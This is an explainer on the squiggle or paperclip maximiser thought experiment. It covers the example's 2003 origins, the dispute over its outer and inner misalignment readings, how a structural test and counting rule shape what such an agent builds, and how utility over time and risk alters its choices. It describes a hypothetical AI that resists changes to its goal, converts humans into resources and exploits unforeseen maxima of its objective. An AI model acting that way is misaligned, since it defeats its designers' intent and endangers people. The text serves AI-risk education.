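# Squiggle maximisers: what it means for an AI to maximise a count of objects that pass a structural test

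## What a squiggle maximiser is and why it became a stock example

A squiggle maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only final goal is for the world to contain as many objects as possible with one fixed structure. The objects, for instance molecules of a certain shape, have no value to anyone else. The AI takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most of them, and everything else, including people, matters to it only as a help or a hindrance. In the older and better-known version, the paperclip maximiser, the objects are paperclips. Since 2003, writers on the risks of advanced AI have used the example to argue that a machine could be extremely capable and still spend its abilities on something pointless.

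### Basic terms

Discussions of such agents use terms from decision theory. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A squiggle maximiser's utility function might assign 5,000 to a world with 5,000 squiggles and 0 to a happy, peaceful world with none. Agents seldom know exactly what their actions will lead to, so they compare actions by *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of 100 squiggles or none has an expected utility of 50, so the agent would choose a guaranteed 60 squiggles instead.

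A *terminal goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a terminal goal. Paperclips are instrumental for an office worker, who uses them to hold paper together. A paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips for their own sake, and electricity only as a means of making them. This difference was at issue in an early exchange on SL4, a mailing list that the American AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Somebody who was treating paperclips as a means suggested that a machine which thought about what they are for might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and end up making magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky answered, apparently in February 2004, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*: "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

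An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers intended. In *outer misalignment*, the designers specify the wrong goal, for example by rewarding the system for producing smiles when they want people to be happy. In *inner misalignment*, training gives the system a goal other than the one specified. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates inner misalignment with human evolution in a podcast conversation, transcribed as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI"* (2018). Natural selection optimised humans for one thing, spreading copies of their genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of goals that don't include it.

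Yudkowsky's entry *Paperclip maximizer*, on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an agent that always picks the action it expects to leave the most paperclips in existence. The agent need not reason perfectly, as long as it compares the actions whose consequences it has worked out and always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips. Talking to Harris, Yudkowsky described the same agent using two questions of fact: how many paperclips would result from a given policy, and which policy would result in a very large number of them? A system that repeatedly works out the answer to the second question and acts on it is a paperclip maximiser. It does not have to believe that paperclips are good, or have any view about what is good.

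### Two origins in 2003

The earliest known public mention of an AI devoted to making paperclips is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. Arguing about hostile AIs, he wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because we bring our full moral outlook to it. He mentioned the paperclips in passing, without presenting them as a new idea or explaining how a machine might come to be devoted to them.

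The other source is *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003), a short conference paper by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. He first mentions paperclips when warning readers not to expect human motives in a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He considers it perfectly possible for such a machine to have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and to resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. Some pages later, he uses paperclips again to show how things could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a "big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

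It is disputed who thought of it first. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that opened on 28 July 2003, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message. But authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may well have written his before March. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites two pieces by Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclip example. When Harris asked in 2018 whether the idea was Bostrom's, Yudkowsky replied "As far as I know, it's me", and then, "It could still be Bostrom." He remembers an earlier and fuller message of his own, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have done so.

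Most people outside this circle credit Bostrom, as Chen does in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014). An older version of *Paperclip maximizer*, on LessWrong's volunteer-edited wiki, also credited him. The edit history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site with the same wiki, shows that an editor replaced this with "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)", and that a further change named Yudkowsky's mailing-list message alone. The surviving evidence supports only the claim that Yudkowsky's message is the first known public use. It is equally consistent with one man borrowing from the other, an unrecorded conversation, or both choosing paperclips independently.

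### Why the goal is a worthless one

Yudkowsky told Harris that he was responding to someone who had said humans have no business constraining minds smarter than their own, since such minds will create something very worthwhile that we cannot foresee. He sympathised with this view but thought it factually mistaken. To answer it, he needed an example of an outcome that a very intelligent machine might bring about and that nobody could call worthwhile. If he had picked a machine that fills the universe with mathematics or strange music, his opponent could have said that this was just the sort of future he had in mind.

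The example is useful partly because nobody is tempted to defend the goal. It is also quick to state, and a listener needs no theory of ethics or computing to understand it. The older LessWrong entry adds that paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, and that nobody is likely to build such a machine. If the example were about winning wars, readers would start taking sides.

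The goal also contains no malice. In a summary of his position that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximiser "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" it could use for paperclips. It would harm a person only because leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. This separates the example from films in which machines turn against their makers out of resentment. It also removes the common reassurance that a machine will be harmless as long as nobody gives it hostile feelings.

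Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wanted an *arbitrary* terminal goal, one that nothing about intelligence would lead you to expect. The idea behind this is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) puts forward with some caveats in *The superintelligent will*. According to this thesis, an agent's intelligence sets almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom's examples of possible sole goals include maximising the number of paperclips, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and calculating the decimal places of pi for ever.

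Other stock goals illustrate different points. One is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In the current version of LessWrong's wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, the worry is that a machine with this goal might convert all available mass into "computronium", the most efficient computing hardware possible. The proof itself would fit on paper, so all of the damage would come from the search for it. A squiggle maximiser shows this less clearly, because squiggles are made of matter and so the goal itself uses matter up. But the proof is a worse example of an arbitrary goal, because mathematicians want it and the machine could stop once it found one, whereas a count of squiggles can always go higher.

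A machine that maximises smiles fails in another way. Its designers chose smiles because happy people smile, but the machine finds ways to produce smiles without happiness. It might rearrange human faces or, in a phrase of Yudkowsky's from 2008, end up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". In the second case it behaves much like a squiggle maximiser, although its designers started with a far more humane aim. The example shows how a measure can stop tracking what it was supposed to measure. Squiggles and the Riemann hypothesis cannot show this, because nobody meant either of them to stand for something else. But the smile example can also leave readers thinking that the designers only needed to choose a better measure.

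Some goals go only partly wrong. After the paperclip example, Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a subtler case, a state of affairs that people might now judge desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia", with things essential to human flourishing lost for good. This may be closer to what many people fear, but it makes a poor teaching example because readers will disagree about how much has been lost.

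### Two readings and a change of name

People tell the story of how the machine got its goal in two incompatible ways. In the first, somebody asks for paperclips and gets them. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an explainer for people who work with data, tells it this way: the AI is "given a single goal", and then pursues it until it has used up the atoms in human bodies. Often the story has a factory in it. The book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) has a system whose owners want more output from a paperclip factory, and continues the tale with words from Bostrom's 2003 paper. That paper contains no such owners. (Bostrom did tell a factory version later, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.)

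In the second reading, the designers ask for something other than paperclips, quite possibly something good, but the process that builds the machine leaves it with a worthless goal instead. Yudkowsky says he intended this version from the start. He told Harris he was worried about a machine ending up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to lie at a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. He called the factory story a distortion. He argued that the first general AI will come from a research laboratory that is trying to build one, since factory software does not become a general AI by itself, and that the people in that laboratory are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips.

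The readings matter because they suggest different remedies. If the trouble is that people ask for the wrong thing, they should take more care over what they ask for, but this will not help if nobody can reliably put a chosen goal into a powerful system. Yudkowsky illustrates the second view with the task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level. The task raises no deep moral question, but it is hard enough to force the AI to invent new biotechnology. He estimates that getting an advanced AI to do this without destroying everything else is already 90 per cent of the work of alignment, "if not 99%", though he does not derive the number from anything.

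In a Twitter exchange on 27 October 2022, Yudkowsky called the common reading "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and described the lesson people draw from it as "false and not valuable". This bewildered some readers, who had met that reading in nearly every introduction to the subject and wondered why he had let it stand for so long. He had objected to it at least as early as the Harris conversation, four years before. Some of these readers also defended a modest form of the common reading. They argued that a machine that does exactly what you say would need extraordinarily precise instructions, and that the paperclip story illustrates this well. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that nobody yet knows how to build a powerful machine that does exactly what you say. Others thought the common reading did practical harm, because a reader who correctly notices that no laboratory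 would order a universe of paperclips may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

The wiki's editors renamed the entry for this reason and replaced "paperclips" with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles", though some mentions of paperclips remain further down the LessWrong page. Nobody would use or order a squiggle, so the new word makes the first reading less likely. The editors also added a historical note. According to the edit history on the Alignment Forum, the note at first stated as fact that the original lesson concerned inner misalignment. A later editor changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this.

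That second editor was right to be cautious, because the message of March 2003 supports neither reading. Yudkowsky did not say in it how the machine acquired its goal, and he wrote about ordinary paperclips, with no mention of molecules. His later testimony is the only evidence for what he had in mind. He may well remember correctly, and finding the fuller message he has been looking for would settle the question. Bostrom's paper does not fit either reading neatly. He never writes that the programmers wanted paperclips, and he does not discuss training, though readers usually class the paper as a story of outer misalignment because the programmers make their mistake in designing the goal system.

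Several LessWrong commenters objected to the renaming. They held that the paperclip maximiser and the squiggle maximiser are different ideas with different lessons, and that even if both came from a single remark, their origin doesn't settle what the terms mean now. One complained that by retagging old posts, the editors were removing from the record a concept that people had really used. Another was happy to keep paperclips as a story for beginners, but took the squiggle version to be a substantive theory of what an AI would do after killing everyone, and asked where anybody had argued for it.

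The objection is fair when applied to the lessons. "Be careful what you ask for" and "you may not get what you ask for, however careful you are" are different warnings, and a writer who uses one name for both will confuse people. The objection is weaker when applied to the agent itself. Once the goal is in place, a machine that counts paperclips reasons in the same way as one that counts squiggles, and knowing how they got their goals would not help anyone predict what they do next. The request for an argument is the most serious of these complaints, because it concerns whether training would ever favour goals of this kind, and no choice of name can answer that. As of October 2025, LessWrong still had the entry in which Yudkowsky defines the paperclip maximiser, with a link to the entry on squiggles.

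### What makes the objects worthless

Under either name, the example depends on the objects being worthless, and Yudkowsky sets a demanding standard for that. He wrote in a later forum discussion that squiggles and paperclips "are of no value even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective on value", where cosmopolitan means willing to find value in things far from human taste. He had told Harris, in MIRI's transcript, that the future may hold things that people today would not understand but would value very highly if they did, whereas a paperclip remains pointless however long you look at it. The wiki's definition is less demanding, requiring only that *humans* would consider the thing "almost worthless". A distant civilisation's art form that no human could perceive might well meet the wiki's definition, but it would not meet Yudkowsky's, since a sufficiently patient outsider could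 come to see the point of it.

Hedonium is a harder case. It is matter arranged in whatever way produces the most happiness, and some hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, have talked of filling the universe with it. From the outside, this would look a lot like a universe of squiggles, with one small pattern repeated everywhere and no people left. Most people find the prospect appalling, but hedonium has sincere defenders who think it is good because it feels pleasure. It therefore doesn't meet the cosmopolitan standard of worthlessness and is not an example of squiggles.

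The standard involves a position on whether it is good to satisfy any preference, whatever the preference is for. Some philosophers hold that it is. On their view, a universe full of squiggles has some value because one agent prefers it, which is why the definition has to say that the objects are worthless to anyone *else*. A defender of the example can reply that the value would belong to the satisfied preference, and that the squiggles themselves would still be pointless. Either way, the case for calling the outcome a catastrophe requires only that the squiggles be worth far less than what the machine destroyed to make them.

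The size of the objects is not essential to the idea, although the phrase "tiny molecular squiggles" has led people to think it is. Yudkowsky has said that the objects could just as well be giant mechanical clocks, and that nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be no more valuable than tiny ones. He guesses that the objects would be small because, if each one scores one point, the way to score the most is to make each as small as it can be while still counting. He thinks this guess is better than random but could turn out false in many ways, and none of his other claims depend on it.

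## Deciding what counts as one squiggle

Specifying a squiggle maximiser's goal starts with defining which objects pass the test and how to count the passing objects in a given lump of matter. Neither is difficult in the way that defining happiness is, but changing one word in either definition can completely change what the agent would fill the world with.

### Structure, function, history and relation

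A *structural test* is a yes-or-no condition on the arrangement of an object's parts. You can apply it by examining the object alone, without knowing its origin or use. For example, a structural test might require a steel wire 10 centimetres long and 1 millimetre thick, with three half-circle bends that all turn the same way. Many ordinary paperclips would come close to passing it. A *functional test* depends on what the object can do, such as whether it can hold ten sheets of paper together without tearing them. A *historical test* depends on how the object came about, such as whether a factory made it. A *relational test* depends on the object's connection to something else, such as whether anyone wants it.

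The everyday word "paperclip" mixes together shape, function and intention. In 1989 a college near Oslo put up a paperclip almost seven metres high, which has the familiar shape but would be useless for holding paper. A staple holds paper, but nobody calls it a paperclip. If you straighten a paperclip to open a phone's SIM tray, people may disagree about whether the wire is still a paperclip, and they might try to settle it by asking what the manufacturer intended or what you mean to do with the wire next.

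Philosophers who define man-made objects usually include an object's history in the definition. Under the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact*, somebody must have made the object intentionally, by modifying some material, and for a purpose. Wood shavings don't qualify, because the carver wasn't trying to produce them. A piece of wire that a storm had bent into the exact shape of a paperclip wouldn't qualify either, even if no examination could tell it from a manufactured one. The entry also describes a difficulty with this definition. People who keep walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden may wear a path without meaning to, and somebody else may make an identical path on purpose by the same process. It seems odd to call only the deliberate one an artifact. A structural test gives identical objects the same result, so both paths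 would pass or both would fail.

Functional and relational tests would also give the agent more ways to raise its score. If a clip counts only when it can hold the paper that people use, the agent could change the clips or the paper. If a clip counts only when someone wants it, the agent could leave the clips alone and produce creatures that want them. Under a structural test, the agent can raise its score only by arranging matter into more objects that pass, which makes its behaviour easier to reason about.

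A squiggle is whatever has the specified structure, and the word has no everyday association with a purpose that could confuse the test. But the wording of the goal can still add a condition that isn't structural. The LessWrong entry describes the agent as maximising squiggles "in the universe" at one point and "in its collection" at another. The second phrase adds a relation, something like ownership, and an agent with that goal would gain by taking squiggles from a rival without making any. The requirement that squiggles have no value to anyone else is also relational, but it is part of our description of the agent and not part of the agent's test, so the agent would count squiggles the same way if people grew fond of them.

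### Diamond as a worked example

The best-known structural test in this literature is probably one for diamond. Yudkowsky's (2015) Arbital article *Diamond maximizer* sets the problem of describing a program that, on a sufficiently powerful computer, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond because its definition seemed physically crisp. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds formed by sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The utility function also depends on how long each atom stays bonded, but the test does not.

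Yudkowsky's definition of diamond fits the real substance. *3D and 2D Representations, Carbon*, a chemistry text, describes X-ray measurements of diamond that show each carbon atom with four others around it at equal distances and angles. An early version of the definition had "three" instead of "four". A reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked "Shouldn't this be four?", and the comments under Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* include the reply "Yep. Fixed, thanks."

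Because of this slip, an agent running on the early version would have made as much graphite as it could and given the inside of a diamond no score. Graphite consists of flat sheets of carbon in which every atom away from the edges bonds to exactly three others.

The corrected test still gives some answers that a jeweller would reject. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has molecules with one carbon atom in the middle, four more around it and twelve hydrogen atoms on the outside. The central atom has four carbon neighbours, so it passes the test and counts as diamond. The four outer carbon atoms each have only one carbon neighbour, so they fail. Neopentane therefore scores one carbon atom in five, whereas every atom in the interior of a diamond scores. An agent with a fixed supply of carbon would get about five times as many points from diamond and would have no reason to make neopentane.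 If total mass is what runs short, the gap is a little wider, because neopentane also uses up mass on hydrogen. It has one passing atom per 72 daltons, compared with one per 12 in diamond. (A dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom.)

The test errs in the opposite direction with adamantane, a small, rigid hydrocarbon. Binns (2014) notes in *Rigidity in carbon and hydrogen* that its carbon–carbon bonds have the same arrangement as those in diamond. Despite this resemblance, adamantane scores zero, because hydrogen atoms take up the remaining bonds and none of its ten carbon atoms has more than three carbon neighbours. This does no harm either, since the agent can still make any amount of ordinary diamond.

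Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as common carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses it as an example of something a diamond maximiser might have to classify after discovering neutrons, as part of a separate problem about what happens to a goal when physics is revised. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. Excluding it would make little difference to what the agent builds, because carbon-12 is the better material anyway. Carbon-14 uses fourteen protons and neutrons per atom instead of twelve, and it slowly decays into nitrogen.

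Lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon, is a more awkward case. Every interior atom has four carbon neighbours, as in diamond, but the layers stack differently. The two score equally, so the agent might fill the world with whichever was easier to make. A designer who cared about the difference would have to add a condition to the test.

### Where the maximum lies

When a powerful agent maximises a test, the outcome depends on which arrangement of matter scores highest, not on how well the test classifies familiar things. Neopentane is a false positive from the designer's point of view, though the agent counts anything that passes as a squiggle. It is harmless because it scores less than diamond for the same materials. A false positive does damage when it scores more than the intended object for the same amount of whatever is scarce, whether carbon, energy or time. The agent would then make that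 object in preference to everything else, even if it is so strange that nobody had thought to check it.

Yudkowsky leaves the exact meaning of "bound" in his definition to the reader and says that "any crisp definition will do", as long as we are confident that it has no *unforeseen maximum* at things we wouldn't see as diamonds. He explains the term in *Unforeseen maximum*. Designers propose a utility function U because the best option they can think of, X, is also good by their own standard, V. The agent searches a wider range of options, which includes some X' that they never considered and that scores higher than X on U but much lower on V. One example is a machine that makes tiny smiling faces instead of happy people.

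Yudkowsky also gives an example from a real discussion at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses. He expected this to motivate science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could do better by building devices that encrypt very regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random and hardly compress until the key arrived, then compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber's proposal gave sensible results for all the activities he had in mind, but he had not thought of the one that scored highest.

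The diamond test has some protection against this. Each carbon atom scores at most one point, so a given supply of carbon scores highest when every atom passes, and a large diamond comes very close to that maximum. The agent could still prefer a strange arrangement if it were easier to make. Suppose the designer defines two carbon atoms as bonded when their nuclei are less than 0.16 nanometres apart, slightly more than the distance in diamond. Carbon atoms squeezed into position would then count even if they shared no electrons, and the agent would squeeze atoms together instead of making diamond if that were easier.

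The same rule applies to tests that nobody writes out by hand. A designer might collect a million paperclips from different manufacturers, pick out the 10,000 most alike, and accept any object that falls within the range of variation in that group. This would exclude plenty of real paperclips, such as triangular plastic ones, but that hardly matters to someone who wants a lot of paperclips, though it would matter enormously if the same method were used to decide who is a person. The designer should worry more about an object unlike any existing paperclip that still falls within the range on everything the test measures, and no sample of existing paperclips would reveal it.

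### One object or many

A test determines whether something is a squiggle, but not how many squiggles a lump of matter contains. A squiggle maximiser counts individual objects, so a trillion identical copies are worth a trillion points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses paper clips to illustrate the difference between a type, the paper clip as a kind of thing, and an instance, one particular paper clip. An agent that counted types instead of instances would try to make as many different designs as possible and gain nothing from a second copy.

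Instances can overlap, however. Suppose the test is "a run of 10 bonded carbon atoms" and the agent has a single chain of 1,000. If overlapping runs count separately, a run can start at any of the first 991 atoms, so the chain contains 991 runs. If no atom may belong to two runs, it contains 100. The rule against overlaps also has to define the count as the largest number of separate runs that will fit, because someone who left nine unused atoms between each run and the next would fit only 53.

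Whether overlapping runs count affects what the agent builds. A hundred separate chains of 10 atoms score 100. Joining them into one chain of 1,000 atoms leaves the score unchanged if overlaps don't count, but raises it to 991 if they do. If overlaps count, a network like diamond scores higher still, because a run that reaches an atom can usually continue in any of three directions. The number of possible runs multiplies at every step and comes to thousands per atom, compared with about one per atom in a chain. An agent with the goal of making short runs of carbon atoms might therefore make diamond.

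The overlap problem is much worse for large objects. A one-gram steel paperclip contains about 10^22 atoms. The clip minus any one of these atoms is still the right shape, so it also passes the test, unless the test is extremely strict. If overlaps count, a single paperclip contains about 10^22 paperclips. Philosophers call this the problem of the many. One remedy is to forbid overlaps. Another is to count only complete objects with nothing else attached, in which case the chain of 1,000 atoms scores zero until the agent cuts it up. The diamond test avoids the problem by counting single atoms. Neighbouring atoms share bonds, but each atom is counted only once.

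### Why small objects usually win

Yudkowsky guesses that squiggles would be tiny. This assumes each complete object scores one point whatever its size, so the same matter scores more when divided into smaller objects. He compares making squiggles small to ordinary thrift, since people don't usually make paperclips the size of skyscrapers or pay a hundred thousand dollars for a cookie they could buy for one dollar.

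The earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. Ignoring which elements are available, that is enough for about 6 × 10^27 one-gram paperclips. A molecule of 600 daltons has a mass of about 10^-24 kilograms, so the same matter would make about 6 × 10^48 such molecules. By switching from clips to molecules, the agent multiplies its score by 10^21. The earth's composition would reduce both figures, since only about a third of its mass is iron and far less is carbon. But even if the molecules had to use an element ten thousand times scarcer than iron, they would still far outnumber the clips.

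The wording of the test determines how far the agent can shrink its objects. If the test covers only shape, the agent can make smaller and smaller clips until there are too few atoms to form the bends. A test that specifies a wire 10 centimetres long and 1 millimetre thick rules out molecule-sized clips, but it would have to allow some tolerance. If the wire may be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 millimetres thick, the agent would make every clip 0.9 millimetres thick and get about 23 per cent more clips from the same steel than at 1 millimetre. The smallest object that passes might be fragile or hard to assemble. Whether it is still the best choice would then depend on how the utility function treats duration and risk.

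An agent maximising diamond would prefer one large diamond to many small ones, even though the test counts individual atoms. An atom passes only if it has four carbon neighbours. Atoms on the surface have too few, and small pieces have more surface for their volume. Roughly one atom in 20 fails for this reason in a cube of diamond 10 nanometres across, compared with roughly one in 20 million in a cube one centimetre across. The advantage of a larger diamond is only a few per cent once the pieces are more than about 10 nanometres wide. The agent would also have to limit the diamond's size, because the pressure inside a sufficiently massive one would force the atoms out of the arrangement that passes the test.

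Changing the unit can reverse the agent's preference for size. Suppose the agent scores a point for each separate object that *contains* a carbon atom with four carbon neighbours, rather than for each such atom. The chemical test is unchanged, but a diamond of any size is now worth one point, so the agent does best by making the lightest molecule that passes. Neopentane, which was harmless under the original rule, now scores far more per gram than any visible diamond. Spiropentane scores higher still because it has the same number of carbon atoms but four fewer hydrogens, and even lighter molecules pass the test.

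## Turning the count into a utility function

With a test and a counting rule, the agent can work out how many squiggles exist at any one moment. But a utility function assigns a number to a whole history of the world, during which squiggles appear, break and decay. The designer has to choose how to turn this changing count into a single number, and how much better it is to have twice as many squiggles. The second choice matters a great deal, but only when the agent is uncertain what its actions will lead to.

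### Counting over time

There are three obvious formulas. Write N(t) for the number of squiggles that exist at time t.

- The *final count* is N(T), the number that exist at some chosen time T.
- The *production total* is the number of squiggles ever made, whether or not they still exist.
- The number of *squiggle-years* is N(t) added up over all time, so a squiggle that lasts ten years scores ten times as much as one that lasts a year.

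Suppose history runs for 1,000 years and ends at time T, and the agent can choose between three plans. Each formula favours a different one.

| Plan | Final count | Production total | Squiggle-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 1 million at the start and keep them | 1 million | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Keep 100,000 at a time, melting and remaking them every year | 100,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
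| Build machinery for 999 years, then make 50 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |

An agent that maximises the final count gains nothing from having squiggles before T. It would keep its matter as machines for as long as they helped, then convert the machines themselves into squiggles just before T. It would lose nothing if the squiggles fell apart a second later, so it would choose the flimsiest design that survives until T.

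The production total encourages the agent to make squiggles repeatedly from the same material. Taken literally, Bostrom's 2003 phrase "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" describes this formula. The formula also needs a rule for when an object counts as new. Some ring-shaped molecules flip between two shapes around 100,000 times a second at room temperature. If only one shape passes the test, and every return to it counts as a new squiggle, a small bottle of such a liquid would produce more squiggles in one second than the number of one-gram paperclips you could make from the earth's mass. The agent would then fill the world with this liquid, or with something that flips faster.

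The more careful formulations include duration. Yudkowsky makes the paperclip maximiser's utility linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Arbital's formula for diamond is the total "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others, which is the time measured by a clock travelling with each atom. Moving clocks run slow, so without this rule the designer would have to specify which clock to use. Under this formula, an atom travelling at 87 per cent of the speed of light would score about half as much per year as one at rest.

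Under a duration formula, the agent cares about durability and is extremely patient. If its squiggles will last for 10^12 years, delaying production by a million years reduces the total by only a millionth. It would spend those years preparing if that let it make even 0.001 per cent more squiggles.

Discounting the future removes this patience. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, each year's squiggles count for 1 per cent less than the previous year's, and a squiggle that lasts for ever scores only about 100 squiggle-years. The agent would delay production to build more machinery only while the machinery grew by more than about 1 per cent a year. A squiggle 10,000 years from now is worth about 2 × 10^-44 of one today. Bostrom points out in a note to *Superintelligence* that discounting need not end an agent's expansion, because it shrinks the value of the resources a later expedition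 uses and the value of those it gains by the same factor, apart from a constant. But the constant can be enormous, since the gains arrive after the resources are used. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, and at 1 per cent a year that delay divides the value of anything found there by roughly 10^10,900, which is more than the matter in any galaxy could make up for.

Without discounting or a final date, there may be no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can press a button once, and receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but if the agent waits forever it gets nothing. A squiggle maximiser would face the same problem if it had a factory that kept growing and that it could convert into squiggles only once. Wyeth and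 Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only negligibly. The rewards in the example never reach 1, so the problem comes from being able to wait indefinitely, not from the size of the reward.

### How a count differs from a person's preferences

Decision theory permits a utility function that counts squiggles, because it requires only that preferences over outcomes be consistent. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A preference for more squiggles easily meets such requirements. The utility function is unusual because it ignores everything except the count.

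A woman who likes tomatoes is planning a vegetable garden. Six plants will feed her household all summer. She might find room for a seventh, but she would pay somebody to take away the six-hundredth. An agent whose only goal is to maximise the number of tomato plants never reaches satiation, because it gains one point from each additional plant, whether there are already six or a trillion.

She also wants beans and some flowers, and would give up two of the tomato plants to get them. The agent would never make that trade, because a garden with some of everything scores lower than one with only tomatoes. It is easy to underestimate how much depends on this taste for variety. In an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) commentary on Bostrom's book, John Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's example of an alien species that shares almost all human values but gets bored much less easily.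 The species might use most of its computing power to replay one peak experience again and again, with slightly different pixel colours.

The gardener values tomatoes more if she has basil to eat with them, and less if a neighbour has just brought her a crate of them. For the agent, the value of another plant never depends on what else exists, so it can score each field separately and add the results. This also makes the goal quick to write down.

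A gardener who wants more tomatoes might still refuse to dig up her neighbour's lawn at night, without comparing the extra tomatoes with the neighbour's annoyance. Philosophers call this kind of limit a side constraint. A utility function that only counts objects has no side constraints, and adding a penalty wouldn't create one. If each plant is worth one point, an agent that loses 1,000 points for digging up a lawn will still do it for 1,001 plants.

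Finally, she wants tomatoes for herself and her family, and part of the pleasure is growing them. The agent's utility function has no term for the agent or any person, so it doesn't matter to the agent who grows the plants, who eats them, or whether they are eaten at all. If a rival could grow more with the same land, the agent would hand over the land. The agent would want to survive only as a means to tomatoes, so it would let the rival turn it into compost if that produced one more plant.

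Some readers conclude from such contrasts that the example is useless. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that people *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. They pursue several modest goals, such as having enough food, keeping warm and caring for their families, and seldom try to combine them into a single quantity. The commenter thought that a sensibly designed mind would do the same, and told the others to stop discussing paperclip maximisers. Somebody replied that human minds are messy because natural selection shaped them, and that a designer starting from scratch could supply one utility function. The commenter may well be right about what people would build on purpose, but that doesn't make the count utility incoherent or settle what a process that nobody fully controls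 might produce.

### The same ranking with different attitudes to risk

Someone who wants "as many squiggles as possible" prefers, between two outcomes that are certain, the one with more squiggles. Infinitely many utility functions give this ranking, including N (the number of squiggles), the square root of N, N squared and log10(1 + N), because each rises whenever N does. An agent that always knew what its actions would lead to would act the same way under any of them.

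The functions can lead to different choices when the agent is offered a gamble. Suppose it can have 10^27 squiggles for certain, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10^31 and otherwise none. An agent with utility N takes the gamble because the expected count is 10^28, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent with utility log10(1 + N) refuses, because the certain option has a utility of 27, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of a utility of 31 has an expected utility of only 0.031.

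It helps to ask how likely the big prize would have to be before each agent accepted:

- With utility N squared, the agent accepts at anything better than 1 in 100 million.
- With utility N, it accepts at anything better than 1 in 10,000.
- With the square root of N, it needs better than 1 in 100.
- With log10(1 + N), it needs better than 27 in 31, or about 87 per cent.

Only the linear function is neutral to risk, meaning that the agent values a gamble at the average number of squiggles it would yield. Multiplying the function by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the agent's choices, so squiggles could equally be counted in dozens. Strictly speaking, the linear function is also the only one of the four that is a count utility, since under the others the value of another squiggle depends on how many there already are.

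The logarithmic agent is so cautious that people would find it strange. It values going from no squiggles to 9 as highly as going from 10^27 to 10^28, because each adds one point. It would choose a certain 10^20 squiggles over a 40 per cent chance of 10^48 (20 points against 19.2), even though the expected number of squiggles from the gamble is more than 10^27 times larger. This is why *Superintelligence 12* lists risk-averse preferences, a suggestion it credits to Anna Salamon, among the kinds that don't lend themselves to ambitious investments. An agent like this might settle for a modest guaranteed supply instead of risking everything on a grand scheme. But this protection is fragile, because the same agent would take the gamble if the chance of success were 42 per cent.

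Risk aversion also matters much less when the agent can spread its bets. Suppose it can divide its 10^27 squiggles into 10,000 equal stakes and gamble each separately, at the same odds and for the same ten-thousandfold prize. It can expect about ten wins, and the chance of no wins is about 1 in 22,000. The logarithmic agent's expected utility is then close to 28, compared with 27 for keeping the squiggles, so it now gambles too.

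### Gambles with no largest prize

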